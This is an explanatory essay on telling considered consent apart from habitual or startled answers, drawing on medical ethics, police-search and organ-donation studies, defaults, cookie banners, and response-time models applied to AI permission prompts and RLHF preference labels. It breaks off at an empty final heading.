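# Telling considered consent apart from reflexive or startled responses

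## What makes an answer considered?

Considered consent is agreement that a person gives after understanding a request and weighing what matters to them in it. People also agree out of habit, politeness or alarm, and the resulting nod, signature or click can look the same. Doctors, survey researchers and privacy regulators have struggled for decades to tell the difference. The problem now affects AI too, because people answer AI systems many times a day, and developers use those answers both as permission for what a system does next and as training data.

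A developer might use a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on the developer's own computer. Before each command, the agent stops and shows a permission prompt, which asks the developer to approve or refuse the command. The developer reads the first few commands, but by the hundredth presses "approve" while looking at another window. This is ordinary behaviour. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of such prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

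For example, a company might pay an annotator to compare chatbot replies. The annotator sees a user's question and two answers, picks the left one, and moves on to the next pair. The company stores the choice as a preference label, a record that a person judged one AI output better than another, and trains its next model on it.

People can make the same click for different reasons, so a click alone doesn't show what they want. The developer may have judged the command safe, or may only have wanted the prompt to go away. The annotator may have found the left reply better, chosen it because it was longer, or had no view and forty more pairs to finish.

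### Permitting and ranking

The developer's click is an act of consent that gives permission. As Dougherty writes in *Consent* (2021), this kind of consent "releases people from duties", so a surgeon who had a duty not to cut may do so once the patient consents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* adds that people consent to an action under a certain description of it. This matters for AI agents because someone who approves "clean up the project folder" has not obviously approved deleting the only copy of a dataset, even if the clean-up command does that.

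The annotator's click records a preference and doesn't give permission for anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". A person can consent to something without preferring it to the alternatives. For example, a developer can permit a command while wishing the agent had found a neater one. Preference without consent is also possible, as when an annotator prefers one of two replies but thinks nobody should ever receive either.

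Theorists disagree about what consent is. *The Case for Consent Pluralism* sets out three views: that it is a mental state, a form of behaviour, or a mixture of the two. If consent is behaviour, a user's hundredth click to approve a command is consent just as much as the first, but if it is a mental state, the hundredth click counts only if the user actually acquiesces. In practice, software works as if consent were behaviour, since it runs the command when the user clicks.

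A preference is an evaluation in someone's head. An annotator's answer is a report of a preference, and people can give one without having the preference. Preferences often have gaps. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who knows which of five objects they like best has no need to rank the other four. If an interface makes them choose between two of those four, they will give an answer anyway. The same entry separates gaps that can close in only one way, typically because the person has not yet reflected, from gaps that could close in several ways and gaps that cannot close at all. Telling an annotator to slow down will therefore help in some cases and do little in others. Where reflection could have led either way, a slower annotator will answer more carefully but might still have given the opposite answer.

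### When consent is valid

Medical ethics has the most developed account of what consent needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual formula is that valid consent is informed, voluntary and competent. Consent is informed when the person has received the relevant facts and, on most views, understood them. Understanding is the harder part. For example, many people who join placebo-controlled trials don't grasp that they might not get the treatment. Consent is voluntary when nobody has extracted it, for instance by threatening to make the person seriously worse off. Competence is the capacity to make the decision at all, which an unconscious patient lacks.

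Data protection law adds that consent should be specific. The European Union's main privacy law, the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes". The data subject is the person whose data an organisation wants to use, and they must signal agreement through a statement or a clear positive action. The definition does not mention competence, although a separate article covers children.

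The European Data Protection Board (2020) explained how regulators read these words in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679*. A photo-editing app that refuses to work unless users share their location for advertising does not obtain free consent, because they have no real choice. An employer who asks staff to agree to cameras in the workplace will rarely obtain it either. A box the company has already ticked does not count as consent, and neither does scrolling down a page. A deliberate swipe can count if the screen makes clear what the swipe means.

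Most of these conditions concern the asker and the setting. A regulator can inspect the wording, the boxes and the consequences of refusing, but it is much harder to check whether the person thought about the answer. The European Data Protection Board acknowledges this. It describes "click fatigue", in which people meet so many requests that the requests lose their warning effect and eventually nobody reads them. Its guidelines leave companies to find a remedy, though EU governments have since proposed a small one. Their negotiating position, which is not yet law, would make a website wait four months after a refusal before asking again (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*).

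Philosophers have debated the case of a patient who gets a clear explanation and could follow it with a little effort, but does not bother. Some of those surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy hold that her consent is still valid because the doctor gave her a fair opportunity to understand. Others reply that a doctor who notices the misunderstanding has reason to explain again. On the fair-opportunity view, a developer who approves the hundredth command without reading it has authorised it, because he could have read it. That may well settle who is to blame if the command wipes a disk, but it doesn't settle whether the developer wanted the command to run, which is what a permission prompt is meant to establish.

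Validity and consideration are therefore different properties, and the rest of the vocabulary concerns consideration.

### Considered, reflexive and startled answers

An answer is considered if the person understood the question and weighed what mattered to them in it before answering. For example, a developer sees a command that deletes a folder, checks what the folder holds, remembers that a backup exists, and approves. A considered answer need not be correct or wise, so this approval would still count as considered even if the backup turned out to be corrupt.

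A reflexive answer comes from habit, politeness or the wish to get past the question, not from weighing it. The standard example is answering "approve" for the hundredth time.

A startled answer comes under surprise, alarm or acute stress, before the person has taken the question in. Suppose the agent interrupts the developer with a red warning that someone is copying the customer database, next to a button that cuts off all access. The developer hits the button within a second, and the "intruder" turns out to be a colleague's scheduled backup. Habit played no part, because the developer had never seen such a warning before. The developer answered before there was time to read the question, which is almost the opposite of the failure at the hundredth prompt, when the question has become too familiar to read.

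Psychologists commonly explain such differences with a dual-process model, in which a more intuitive process and a more deliberate one interact in reasoning. Intuitive thinking is fast and mostly automatic. It recognises a familiar pattern and responds with little effort, as when a developer sees the command that runs the project's tests and knows at once that it is fine. Deliberate thinking is slow and takes effort because the person has to hold several steps in mind, as when the developer works out which files a wildcard pattern would match. Researchers have used the distinction to explain logical errors, cooperation and moral judgment. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2022) recounts these uses before disputing some of the assumptions behind the distinction. In this model, reflexive and startled answers both come mainly from the fast process, while a considered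 answer relies at least partly on slow thinking, done either now or earlier.

A reflexive answer can express a settled preference, meaning one that stays the same over time and across equivalent ways of asking, and that the person endorses on reflection. For example, someone who decided years ago to refuse all advertising cookies, and has never regretted it, might now refuse them in half a second. People can also think hard about a question that is new to them and still reach an answer they would not have reached on another day.

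Psychologists call that second case a constructed preference, which a person forms while answering, based on whatever the question makes prominent. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) collects the classic evidence and applies it to annotators. In one well-known pattern, people pick A over B in a direct choice but rate B higher on a numerical scale. An annotator might do something similar when comparing two replies to a user who asks whether to lend money to a brother. If the instructions have just mentioned warmth, the gentler reply looks better, and if they have just mentioned practical advice, the blunter one does. The annotator isn't being careless, since both considerations are real and the annotator had never had to weigh one against the other.

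A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues use the example of generic greetings, which offer no basis for a preference. Most annotators have no opinion on whether "Hello, how can I help?" beats "Hi, what can I do for you?", but they still have to choose one. The researchers treat constructed preferences as a partial signal of a person's values and non-attitudes as no signal at all. They concede that the two overlap, and that many comparisons, especially between a clearly good reply and a clearly bad one, probably rest on stable preferences.

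### How a click becomes training data

Developers turn preference labels into behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The standard procedure has three steps.

1. Annotators see pairs of outputs for the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers like comparisons because people often find them easier than giving a score, and make them more reliably, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains.
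2. The developers fit a reward model to the labels. This is a second model that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, which should be higher for the replies that annotators chose.
3. They train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from a reference version of itself.

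The second step needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ for the scores of two replies to the same prompt. The chance that a person prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

This is a logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 for A gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Adding ten points to every reply's score would change no prediction, so, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, comparisons can never determine the absolute level of a score. Developers fit the model by adjusting the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Each label contributes a loss of $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the annotator's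 choice.

The formula has no term for how the person chose. *RENEW* (2026) writes each record as the pair plus a label, which is 0 or 1 to mark the preferred item, or 0.5 for a tie. No label means "did not read" or "has no opinion". If the reward model currently scores A above B by 1, a click for A widens the gap with a force of 0.27, which is one minus the predicted 73% probability of that click. The force is the same whether the annotator spent four minutes on the pair or half a second. A click for B pushes the other way with a force of 0.73, because its predicted probability was only 27%. A careless click that contradicts the current scores therefore moves them further than a careful click that agrees with them.

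Careless clicks only partly average out, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose careful annotators would choose reply A over reply B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 2.2. If half the annotators click at random, A's share falls to 70% and the fitted gap to about 0.85. The reward model still ranks the replies correctly but understates how strongly careful annotators prefer A. If that half instead always chooses the longer reply, and B is longer, A's share drops to 45%. The reward model then ranks B first, and collecting more labels from the same people will only make that ranking look more certain.

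The model allows for inconsistency, which Ghafouri and colleagues accept as a partial defense of it. If an annotator picks A in 75% of contexts, one can reasonably call that a weak preference and train on it. But the same 75% could come from people who have no preference and follow the layout of the screen, and the formula assigns both groups the same score gap.

Telling considered consent apart from a reflexive or startled response takes information beyond the label itself. The timing test measures how long the answer took, on the theory that weighing a question needs time. The reframing test checks whether the answer stays the same when the question is put in different words or a different order. The re-asking test repeats the original question to the same person later, without showing them their first answer.

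## What makes people say yes or no without considering it?

All three tests check for signs that someone answered without weighing the choice. Researchers have closely studied four causes of this: pressure from the person asking, alarm, an option that takes effect unless someone changes it, and repetition.

### Social pressure

Refusing someone face to face is awkward because it can suggest that the request was improper or that the asker can't be trusted. Many people agree to things they would rather not do because agreeing is less uncomfortable. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019), Sommers and Bohns measured how strong this pressure is and whether outsiders can see it. They were interested in police searches, because American police don't need a warrant when the person agrees to a search.

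In the first experiment, a student experimenter in everyday clothes met participants in a university laboratory. Before the study supposedly began, the experimenter asked them to unlock their phones and hand them over, saying that she or he needed to take the phone out of the room for a moment "to check for some things". A second group sat in the same laboratory, read a description of this request and said what they would do. Of the 103 people who faced the real request, 100 handed over their phones, 56 of them without hesitation. Most people in the second group expected to refuse, and 14% thought that a reasonable person would comply.

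The second experiment repeated this with about 200 more students. Half also learned that they had the right to refuse, and that refusing would not affect their participation or pay. In the follow-up, *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, Sommers and Bohns (2024) asked people to let an experimenter read the search history on their phones. They found the same gap when they asked to search bags, and again in a more representative sample.

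| Request | Agreed when really asked | Expected to agree when imagining it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over an unlocked phone (first experiment, 2019) | 97.1% | 27.6% |
| Hand over an unlocked phone (second experiment, 2019) | 90.4% | 12.2% |
| Hand over an unlocked phone, after a reminder of the right to refuse (2019) | 83.0% | 30.4% |
| Let an experimenter read the browser history (2024) | 92% | 27% |

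With the reminder, 81% of participants believed they could refuse without penalty, compared with 30% without it. Yet most still handed over their phones, and they did not report feeling significantly freer to say no. Sommers and Bohns conclude that people comply for social reasons, so telling them their rights does little. That is plausible, but the fall in compliance from 90% to 83% comes from groups of about fifty people each, and an experiment of that size could easily miss a real drop of ten points or more.

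The gap between real and imagined compliance also appears outside the laboratory. In six months of 2006, Los Angeles police asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search, and all but three agreed. Online participants, who could earn a dollar for a nearly exact guess, estimated on average that 65% had agreed. Drivers may have reasons to agree that students lack. In interviews after traffic stops in Ohio, many drivers said they had agreed because they expected the police to search them anyway.

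None of this proves that people agreed without thinking. A student might sensibly judge that a university laboratory is a safe place to hand over a phone, and the people who only imagined the request may have been wrong. The best evidence against this explanation is that 17 of the 91 people who handed over their phones in the second experiment said afterwards that a reasonable person would have refused. So about a fifth of those who complied did something they thought unreasonable. The true share could be higher, since people have a motive to call what they have just done reasonable.

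*Citizens found to often act against self-interest in granting police consent* (Greco, 2024) reports that, in the follow-up, people who had faced the request described more mindlessness than those who had only imagined it predicted. Both groups also underestimated how many people would agree. The true figure was 95%, but those who had only imagined the request guessed 44% on average, and those who had just faced it guessed 67%. Even people who had just given in seem to have thought that many others would refuse.

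The pressure to say yes to avoid offending someone should be weaker on a screen, because a dialog box can't be offended. Some old evidence for this comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Fewer participants obeyed when the experimenter gave the instructions by telephone.

### Alarm and acute stress

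Doctors who test treatments for heart attacks have to ask for consent from patients who are frightened and in pain, may have had morphine, and need treatment quickly. Williams, French and White (2003), in *Informed consent during the clinical emergency of acute myocardial infarction*, studied 399 such patients who were eligible for HERO-2, a trial of a blood-thinning drug, at 16 hospitals in New Zealand and Australia. Only 63 of 346 patients (18%) read the information sheet before they agreed or refused. When the researchers assessed 145 patients' competence to decide, they ranked 52% at the lowest grade and judged another 18% not competent to consent.

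Stress isn't the only possible explanation. The study had no comparison group of calm patients, and the sheet required the reading level of someone finishing school at 18, while only 22% of the patients had any education beyond secondary school. Patients who skipped the sheet may also have listened to the doctor. *The REFLO-STEMI trial comparing intracoronary adenosine, sodium nitroprusside and standard therapy*, the protocol for a later heart-attack trial, cites an older trial in which 95% of patients remembered receiving a spoken explanation and only 37% remembered the written form. The 18% figure therefore probably overstates how many people decided without information, although remembering an explanation is not the same as understanding it.

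Most patients also seem glad to have been asked for consent. Olsson, Ring and colleagues (2020), in *Patient experience of the informed consent process during acute myocardial infarction*, questioned 414 people a week after they had joined a Swedish trial during a heart attack. Nearly all remembered being asked, and 85% of those felt positive about it. Only 5% would have preferred to join first and hear about it later. However, all of these people had said yes, and the trial's own nurses asked the questions.

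People who refuse may feel more rushed than those who consent. Olsson and colleagues also cite HERO-2's finding that 61% of patients who declined thought they had had too little time to consider, compared with 25% of those who consented. About 6% of patients declined the Swedish trial itself. In a British trial of the same two drugs, doctors enrolled patients without asking and sought their consent the next day, when only 4 of 1,829 refused. But the British patients had already had the drug and only had to decide whether to stay in the study, while the Swedish patients were deciding whether to enter an experiment. The difference in refusal rates therefore doesn't show that a night's rest would have prevented most of the Swedish refusals.

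Laboratory experiments can isolate the effects of stress more cleanly. Researchers typically have volunteers give an unprepared speech to stern judges or hold a hand in iced water, then compare their choices with those of a calm group. *Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Starcke and Brand, 2016) pooled 32 data sets and found that stressed volunteers made somewhat worse and riskier choices, a small difference of 0.17 standard deviations. A later meta-analysis of 11 studies, *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, found that stress did not consistently make people more likely to choose a smaller sum soon over a larger sum later, whether the money was real or hypothetical.

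When stress does affect a decision, people may still understand the question but weigh it less finely. In one experiment, reported in *Trait Anxiety Leads to "Better" Performance*, stressed participants in a gambling task seemed to take in the odds as well as calm ones did, but they adjusted their bets less when the odds changed. That was the only significant difference among several measures on the task, so it could be chance.

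Ordinary stress evidently doesn't make people choose at random. But laboratory volunteers get clear instructions and time to read them. In an emergency, people may have to answer before they understand the question, and these experiments don't test that.

### The startled no

People in shock often find it easier to say no, because that ends the conversation and seems to leave things as they are. Most of the evidence for this comes from organ donation, where hospital staff often have to ask families soon after a sudden death and a refusal quickly becomes final.

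Rodrigue, Cornell and Howard (2008), in *The instability of organ donation decisions by next-of-kin*, asked American relatives by telephone whether they would make the same decision again. Of the 147 who had agreed to donation, 94% would. Of the 138 who had refused, 64% would refuse again, 27% would now consent and 9% were unsure. The odds of regretting a refusal were about a quarter as high for relatives who felt they had had enough time as for those who did not. The ratio was similar for relatives who had learned of the death before anyone raised donation.

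Estimates of regret vary widely. *Families who previously refused organ donation would agree to donate* (Morais, da Silva and colleagues, 2012) reports that about half of the Brazilian relatives surveyed would agree in a new situation, although its figures are inconsistent (36 of 69, from a sample of 61). Someone can expect to agree next time without regretting the last refusal, because the new situation might involve a relative whose wishes the family knew.

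The Organ and Tissue Authority's *National Study of Family Experiences of Organ and Tissue Donation* (2023), from Australia, suggests otherwise. In that study, 83% of those who had refused would decide the same way again, 7% would decide differently and 10% were undecided. Only 34 of them took part, a response rate of 7%, so people with painful regrets may have stayed away. *Bereaved family members' perspectives of their organ donation decision* (Potter, Perry and Elliott, 2024), also from Australia, found that 97% of relatives stood by their decision three months later, but that figure combines families who agreed with families who refused. The American estimate is probably the most useful of these because it is based on the most refusals and includes a comparison group of people who said yes.

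The timing of the question suggests that some of these refusals were startled. In the Organ and Tissue Authority study, 80% of refusing families had faced the question before or at the same time as they learned that their relative was dying or dead, compared with 46% of consenting families. One relative who refused said the suddenness of the death "didn't give me time to think through more clearly". *Decision making on organ donation* (de Groot, van Hoek and colleagues, 2015) reports much the same from Dutch relatives. Half of those interviewed, mostly from families who had refused, felt that they were not competent to decide in such a crisis. A son whose family had agreed to donation doubted whether people in that position "actually digest the information coming in", so the problem isn't confined to refusals.

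A regretted refusal is not necessarily a startled one, because complaints about time may be partly an excuse. De Groot and colleagues found that most refusing families were torn between helping others and protecting the body, and later justified their decision by citing things like a lack of time or information. Someone who regrets a refusal also has a motive to remember it as rushed.

Events after the decision also affect the two groups differently. Nearly all the Australian families whose relative became a donor found comfort in it, and letters from recipients added to this. Families who refused get no letters. This difference could widen the gap in regret even if both groups had thought equally hard.

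Finally, some families who refuse organ donation have thought about it at length. Relatives quoted in *The obstacles to organ donation following brain death in Iran* feared gossip that they had sold the organs, quarrels at home, or later regret. Social pressure clearly influenced them, but they understood what they were refusing and why.

*The stability of family decisions to consent or refuse organ donation* (Burroughs, Hong and colleagues, 1998), a survey of 225 American relatives, found that people were more satisfied later if they had felt comfortable and confident while deciding, and if they had understood brain death. This fits a more limited version of the claim, that a sizeable minority of refusals probably come before the person has taken in the question. Staff can reduce that number by letting the news sink in first. Whether they should go back to families who have already said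 no is a separate question, which belongs with the limits on repeated requests.

### Defaults

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that changed the default in its pension plan in 1998. New employees previously had to sign up, but after the change the company enrolled them automatically, put 3% of their pay into a low-risk money market fund, and let them opt out or change the settings at any time. Participation among recent hires rose from 49% to 86%.

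Many of the new members also kept the 3% rate and the money market fund, a combination that few earlier employees had picked. The company added 50 cents to every dollar an employee saved, up to 6% of pay, so anyone who stayed at 3% gave up half of the available match.

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, pooled 58 studies with about 74,000 participants. People chose an option more often when it was the default, by 0.68 standard deviations on average, which is a fairly large effect for behavioural research. The results varied widely, and in some studies the default made no difference.

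An average like this can make an intervention look stronger than it is, because journals prefer to publish striking results. In 2022, *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, by Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, combined more than 200 studies of "nudges", small changes to how a choice is set up that leave every option open, and estimated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. The same year, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the data in *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias* and estimated a corrected average of 0.04. They judged the evidence inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults.

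DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided publication bias by obtaining every trial that two American nudge units had run, published or not. Those 126 trials raised the targeted behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, against 8.7 points for nudges in academic journals. But few of the nudge units' trials changed a default. The pension result, a jump of 37 points among a whole company's recent hires, is also hard to dismiss as publication bias.

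The stronger doubt about pension defaults is how long their effects last. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) followed savings in nine company plans. Employees often changed jobs, sometimes before they had earned the right to keep the employer's contributions, and many took their money out when they left. After allowing for this, the paper found that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only about 0.6% of income. Default increases in the contribution rate added only another 0.3%, partly because many employees opted out. People who accept a default on their first day may therefore undo much of its effect later, when they have a reason to consider it.

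None of these totals reveals whether people thought about the default. They could have kept it for any of three reasons:

- **Effort.** Changing a default takes time and paperwork. An employee who would slightly prefer to save 5% may decide that the difference isn't worth an evening with the forms.
- **Implied advice.** An employee may assume that the company chose 3% because someone qualified thought it sensible. That could be a mistake, but it is a reason.
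- **Inattention.** An employee may never notice that there was a choice, or may throw away the letter that explains it.

When employees keep a default pension setting, only inattention shows that they didn't consider the choice. An employee who finds the forms too much trouble has weighed a small gain against a small effort, and one who trusts the company has treated the default as evidence of a good choice. Either might keep the same setting after discussing it carefully. Procrastination is harder to classify, because someone can sincerely intend to think about their pension soon and still put it off for ten years.

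Researchers have found signs of all these influences. Madrian and Shea noticed that employees hired under the old rules, who were not enrolled automatically, also became more likely to choose the default fund if they signed up after the change. Implied advice can explain this, but inattention can't, because these employees had to fill in the form themselves. Jachimowicz and colleagues likewise found larger default effects where people could read the default as a recommendation.

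People can also accept a default to avoid the effort of thinking. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees of an Afghan company to be in or out of a savings scheme by default. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as a 50% employer subsidy. Further experiments suggested that people kept the default mainly because they put off unpleasant tasks and found it tiring to think through the options.

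Requiring an answer can show how many people have never decided. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a company that had required new employees to say whether they wanted to join the pension plan, and later switched to treating silence as a no. Initial enrolment was 28 percentage points higher when employees had to answer. Evidently, many of those who stayed silent under the later system had not decided against saving. It is harder to say what an observer can infer about people's preferences when their answers change with the default, and the same question arises when answers change with the wording.

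### Consent dialogs and repeated warnings

Cookie banners combine several of these influences, since they have defaults, make some answers harder to give than others, and appear constantly. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, varied the banner on a German shopping website and recorded how more than 80,000 visitors responded. Visitors interacted most with banners at the lower left of the screen. They were more willing to accept tracking when the banner offered a simple yes or no than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Highlighted buttons and pre-ticked boxes also had a large effect. The researchers estimated that if websites left every box unticked and asked separately about each purpose, fewer than one visitor in a thousand would actively agree to third-party cookies.

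Many visitors just want to see the page, and many ignore cookie banners. They affect both the high rates of agreement under a persuasive design and the tiny rates under a neutral one, so that last figure doesn't show that 99.9% of visitors object to cookies.

Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, collected 680 consent pop-ups from popular British sites and found that only 11.8% met minimal requirements they had drawn from European law, such as making refusal as easy as acceptance. They then tested different designs on 40 people. Moving the "reject" button off the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting detailed choices on the first screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The experiment was small, but the effect of hiding the reject button was large, and the obvious explanation is that refusing then takes extra clicks.

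Habit can also carry over from one dialog to another. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool versions of a consent request that differed in how polite they were and whether the buttons made clear that people could refuse. Polite wording and voluntary-sounding buttons reduced consent. People agreed more often the more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the long text that a user must accept before a program will install. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that years of such agreements had taught people to click "accept" on anything that looked like one. More than half of users answered within eight seconds, too quickly to have read the text. Indifference to privacy is an unlikely explanation, since these users had chosen to install privacy software.

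Repetition weakens attention even when the message is a warning. Psychologists call this habituation. A response fades when the same stimulus keeps appearing and nothing happens. Habituation is generally useful, since it lets people ignore a ticking clock, and it happens without a decision to stop paying attention. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) repeatedly showed people security warnings in a brain scanner. Activity in areas that process vision fell sharply the second time people saw a warning, but it fell less when the warning looked different each time.

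Less brain activity might only mean that people recognise a familiar message more efficiently. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, therefore followed people for longer and measured their behaviour too. In a five-day experiment, attention to warnings partly recovered between days but still declined over the week. In a separate field experiment, participants installed apps on their phones for three weeks and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. They heeded the warnings much less over time, and again the decline was slower when the warnings' appearance varied. People using an AI coding agent see many more prompts than these participants did.

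People who see warnings repeatedly still heed some of them. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million real warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fraudulent websites. For warnings about a site's security certificate, which are often false alarms, the rate was 70% in Chrome but only 33% in Firefox, where dismissing one took more steps. Some of those who clicked through had probably stopped reading, while others may have learned, correctly, that certificate warnings seldom mean trouble.

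## What does the speed of an answer show?

Böhme and Köpsell could tell from the speed of the answers that many users hadn't read the consent dialog. Response time, the time between seeing a question and answering it, is easy to record. But psychologists disagree about what a quick answer means, so we can't assume that every quick answer is unconsidered.

Suppose two annotators compare the same pair of chatbot replies and both pick the left one, the first in five seconds and the second in twenty. Researchers who use dual-process models have often treated speed as a sign of intuition, which would make the second annotator the more thoughtful one. Researchers who model decisions mathematically would more likely guess that the first annotator saw a clear difference between the replies, while the second could hardly tell them apart. If so, the first annotator's label is more reliable.

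### The drift-diffusion model

The standard mathematical account is the drift-diffusion model, which dates from 1978. In it, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one option. For example, a developer deciding whether to approve an agent's command would go through four steps.

1. The developer reads the command. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) treats this as a fixed "non-decision time", which comes on top of the time that the decision itself takes.
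2. The developer starts with a running total of zero, halfway between a threshold of $+a$ for approving and a threshold of $-a$ for refusing.
3. Considerations come to mind and move the total. Noticing that the command only touches a test folder moves it up, and spotting an unfamiliar option moves it down. On average the total moves at a rate $v$, called the drift, which is larger when the preference is stronger. Random noise pushes it around on the way.
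4. When the total reaches either threshold, the developer gives that answer.

The threshold represents caution. A cautious person sets it far from the starting point, so the decision takes longer but noise is less likely to determine it.

If the noise has a variance of one per unit of time, the chance $P$ of choosing the favoured option and the mean decision time $T$ are

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2av}}, \qquad T = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

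The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from 0 towards 1 as $av$ grows. For someone with no preference, $P$ is 50% and $T$ approaches $a^2$. The units of time are arbitrary, so only comparisons between times matter.

The formula for $P$ is the Bradley–Terry rule that developers use to fit reward models, with $2av$ as the gap between the two scores. Choices alone therefore give only the product of preference strength and caution, so a developer can't tell from them whether a small gap comes from a weak preference or a careless annotator. Partly for this reason, some researchers now design algorithms that also train on response times, as in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025).

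### Four respondents

The table applies the model to four invented people. The first three start halfway between the thresholds. The fourth has no preference but is used to saying yes, and so starts at 0.9, almost at the "yes" threshold. With no drift and a starting point $x$, the chance of a yes is $(a+x)/2a$ and the mean decision time is $a^2 - x^2$.

| Respondent | Drift $v$ | Threshold $a$ | Start | Favoured answer (or yes) | Mean decision time |
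|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference | 2 | 1 | 0 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Weak preference, careful | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Weak preference, careless | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 57% | 0.09 |
| No preference, approves by habit | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 95% | 0.19 |

Suppose an analyst discards every answer from people whose average response time is below 0.5. That removes the careless respondent and the habitual approver, but also the person with the strongest preference. Only the careful respondent remains, and they answer against their own preference about a quarter of the time.

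A cut-off of 0.3 would do better with these four people, but someone with an even stronger preference would fall below it too. With a drift of 5 and the same threshold of 1, that person's mean decision time would be 0.20, about the same as the habitual approver's. Individual decision times also vary widely around these averages. Speed alone therefore can't separate a strong preference from carelessness or habit.

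Speed is more informative when combined with choice rates. The person with a strong preference gives the same answer 98% of the time, and the careless respondent does so 57% of the time. A careful person who is nearly indifferent, with a drift of 0.15 and a threshold of 1, would also have a rate of 57%, but would take 0.99 on average, eleven times as long as the careless one. With both the rate and the time, an analyst can solve the two formulas for $v$ and $a$.

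The habitual approver is harder to identify, because someone who says yes quickly 95% of the time looks much like someone with a strong preference for yes, except in how long their rare refusals take. *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data* (2016) proves that if a person starts halfway between the thresholds, both answers take equally long on average. The person with a strong preference therefore takes 0.48 to give either answer. The habitual approver takes 0.13 to say yes but 1.33 to say no, because the running total has to travel nearly the whole distance between the thresholds to reach a refusal.

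This test needs a lot of data because refusals are rare. The habitual approver refuses about five times in a hundred, and the person with the strong preference about twice. The test also assumes that all the questions are equally hard, which is rarely true of permission prompts. Suppose a careful developer, who starts at zero, sees 90 commands that are clearly fine ($v = 2$) and ten that could go either way ($v = 0$). Most of the refusals come from the ten hard cases, which take longer. The developer's average time is then 0.51 for approvals and 0.87 for refusals, although habit plays no part. A gap between approval and refusal times therefore suggests habit only if it is large, or if it remains when the analyst compares similar commands.

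### Do people behave like the model?

Simple choices about money fit the model's main prediction well. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, analysed experiments on three kinds of choice: a sure amount or a gamble, $25 now or a larger sum later, and a fair or a selfish division of money with a stranger. They used each person's choices to estimate the point at which that person would be indifferent between the options. In all the experiments, people took longest over choices near that point and answered faster the further a choice was from it. Someone who finds $40 in a month about as good as $25 today will hesitate over that offer but decide quickly if the later sum is $54.

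Response times carried information even when people gave the same answer. In one experiment, all 61 participants first had to accept or refuse a gamble with equal chances of winning $12 and losing $7.50. Most refused, and those who took longer to refuse were less averse to losses over the whole experiment. The correlation was moderate, at 0.43, but it came from a single question.

Slower choices were also less stable. Two of the experiments asked every question twice. When people chose between money now and money later, the choices they later reversed took 1.36 seconds, compared with 1.17 seconds for those they repeated. For gambles, the times were 2.36 and 1.4 seconds. The pattern held after Konovalov and Krajbich controlled for how close the two options were in value. At least for choices like these, a slower answer is therefore not a sign of a more settled one.

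But a difference of a fifth of a second is far too small to classify any single answer. Quick answers also occurred at every strength of preference, while very slow ones occurred almost only near indifference. Konovalov and Krajbich could estimate people's preferences reasonably well just from which questions had produced each person's slowest 10% of answers. Slow answers were therefore more informative than quick ones, which makes it harder to use speed to detect careless answers.

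Participants usually made these choices in one to three seconds, and in some experiments they made over 200 of them. Konovalov and Krajbich acknowledge that people may decide differently when they reason through a complex question step by step. A long response time could then reflect careful thought, and two researchers could draw opposite conclusions from the same delay. Comparing two long chatbot replies is probably closer to answering a complex question than to choosing between two sums of money.

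### What response times can prove

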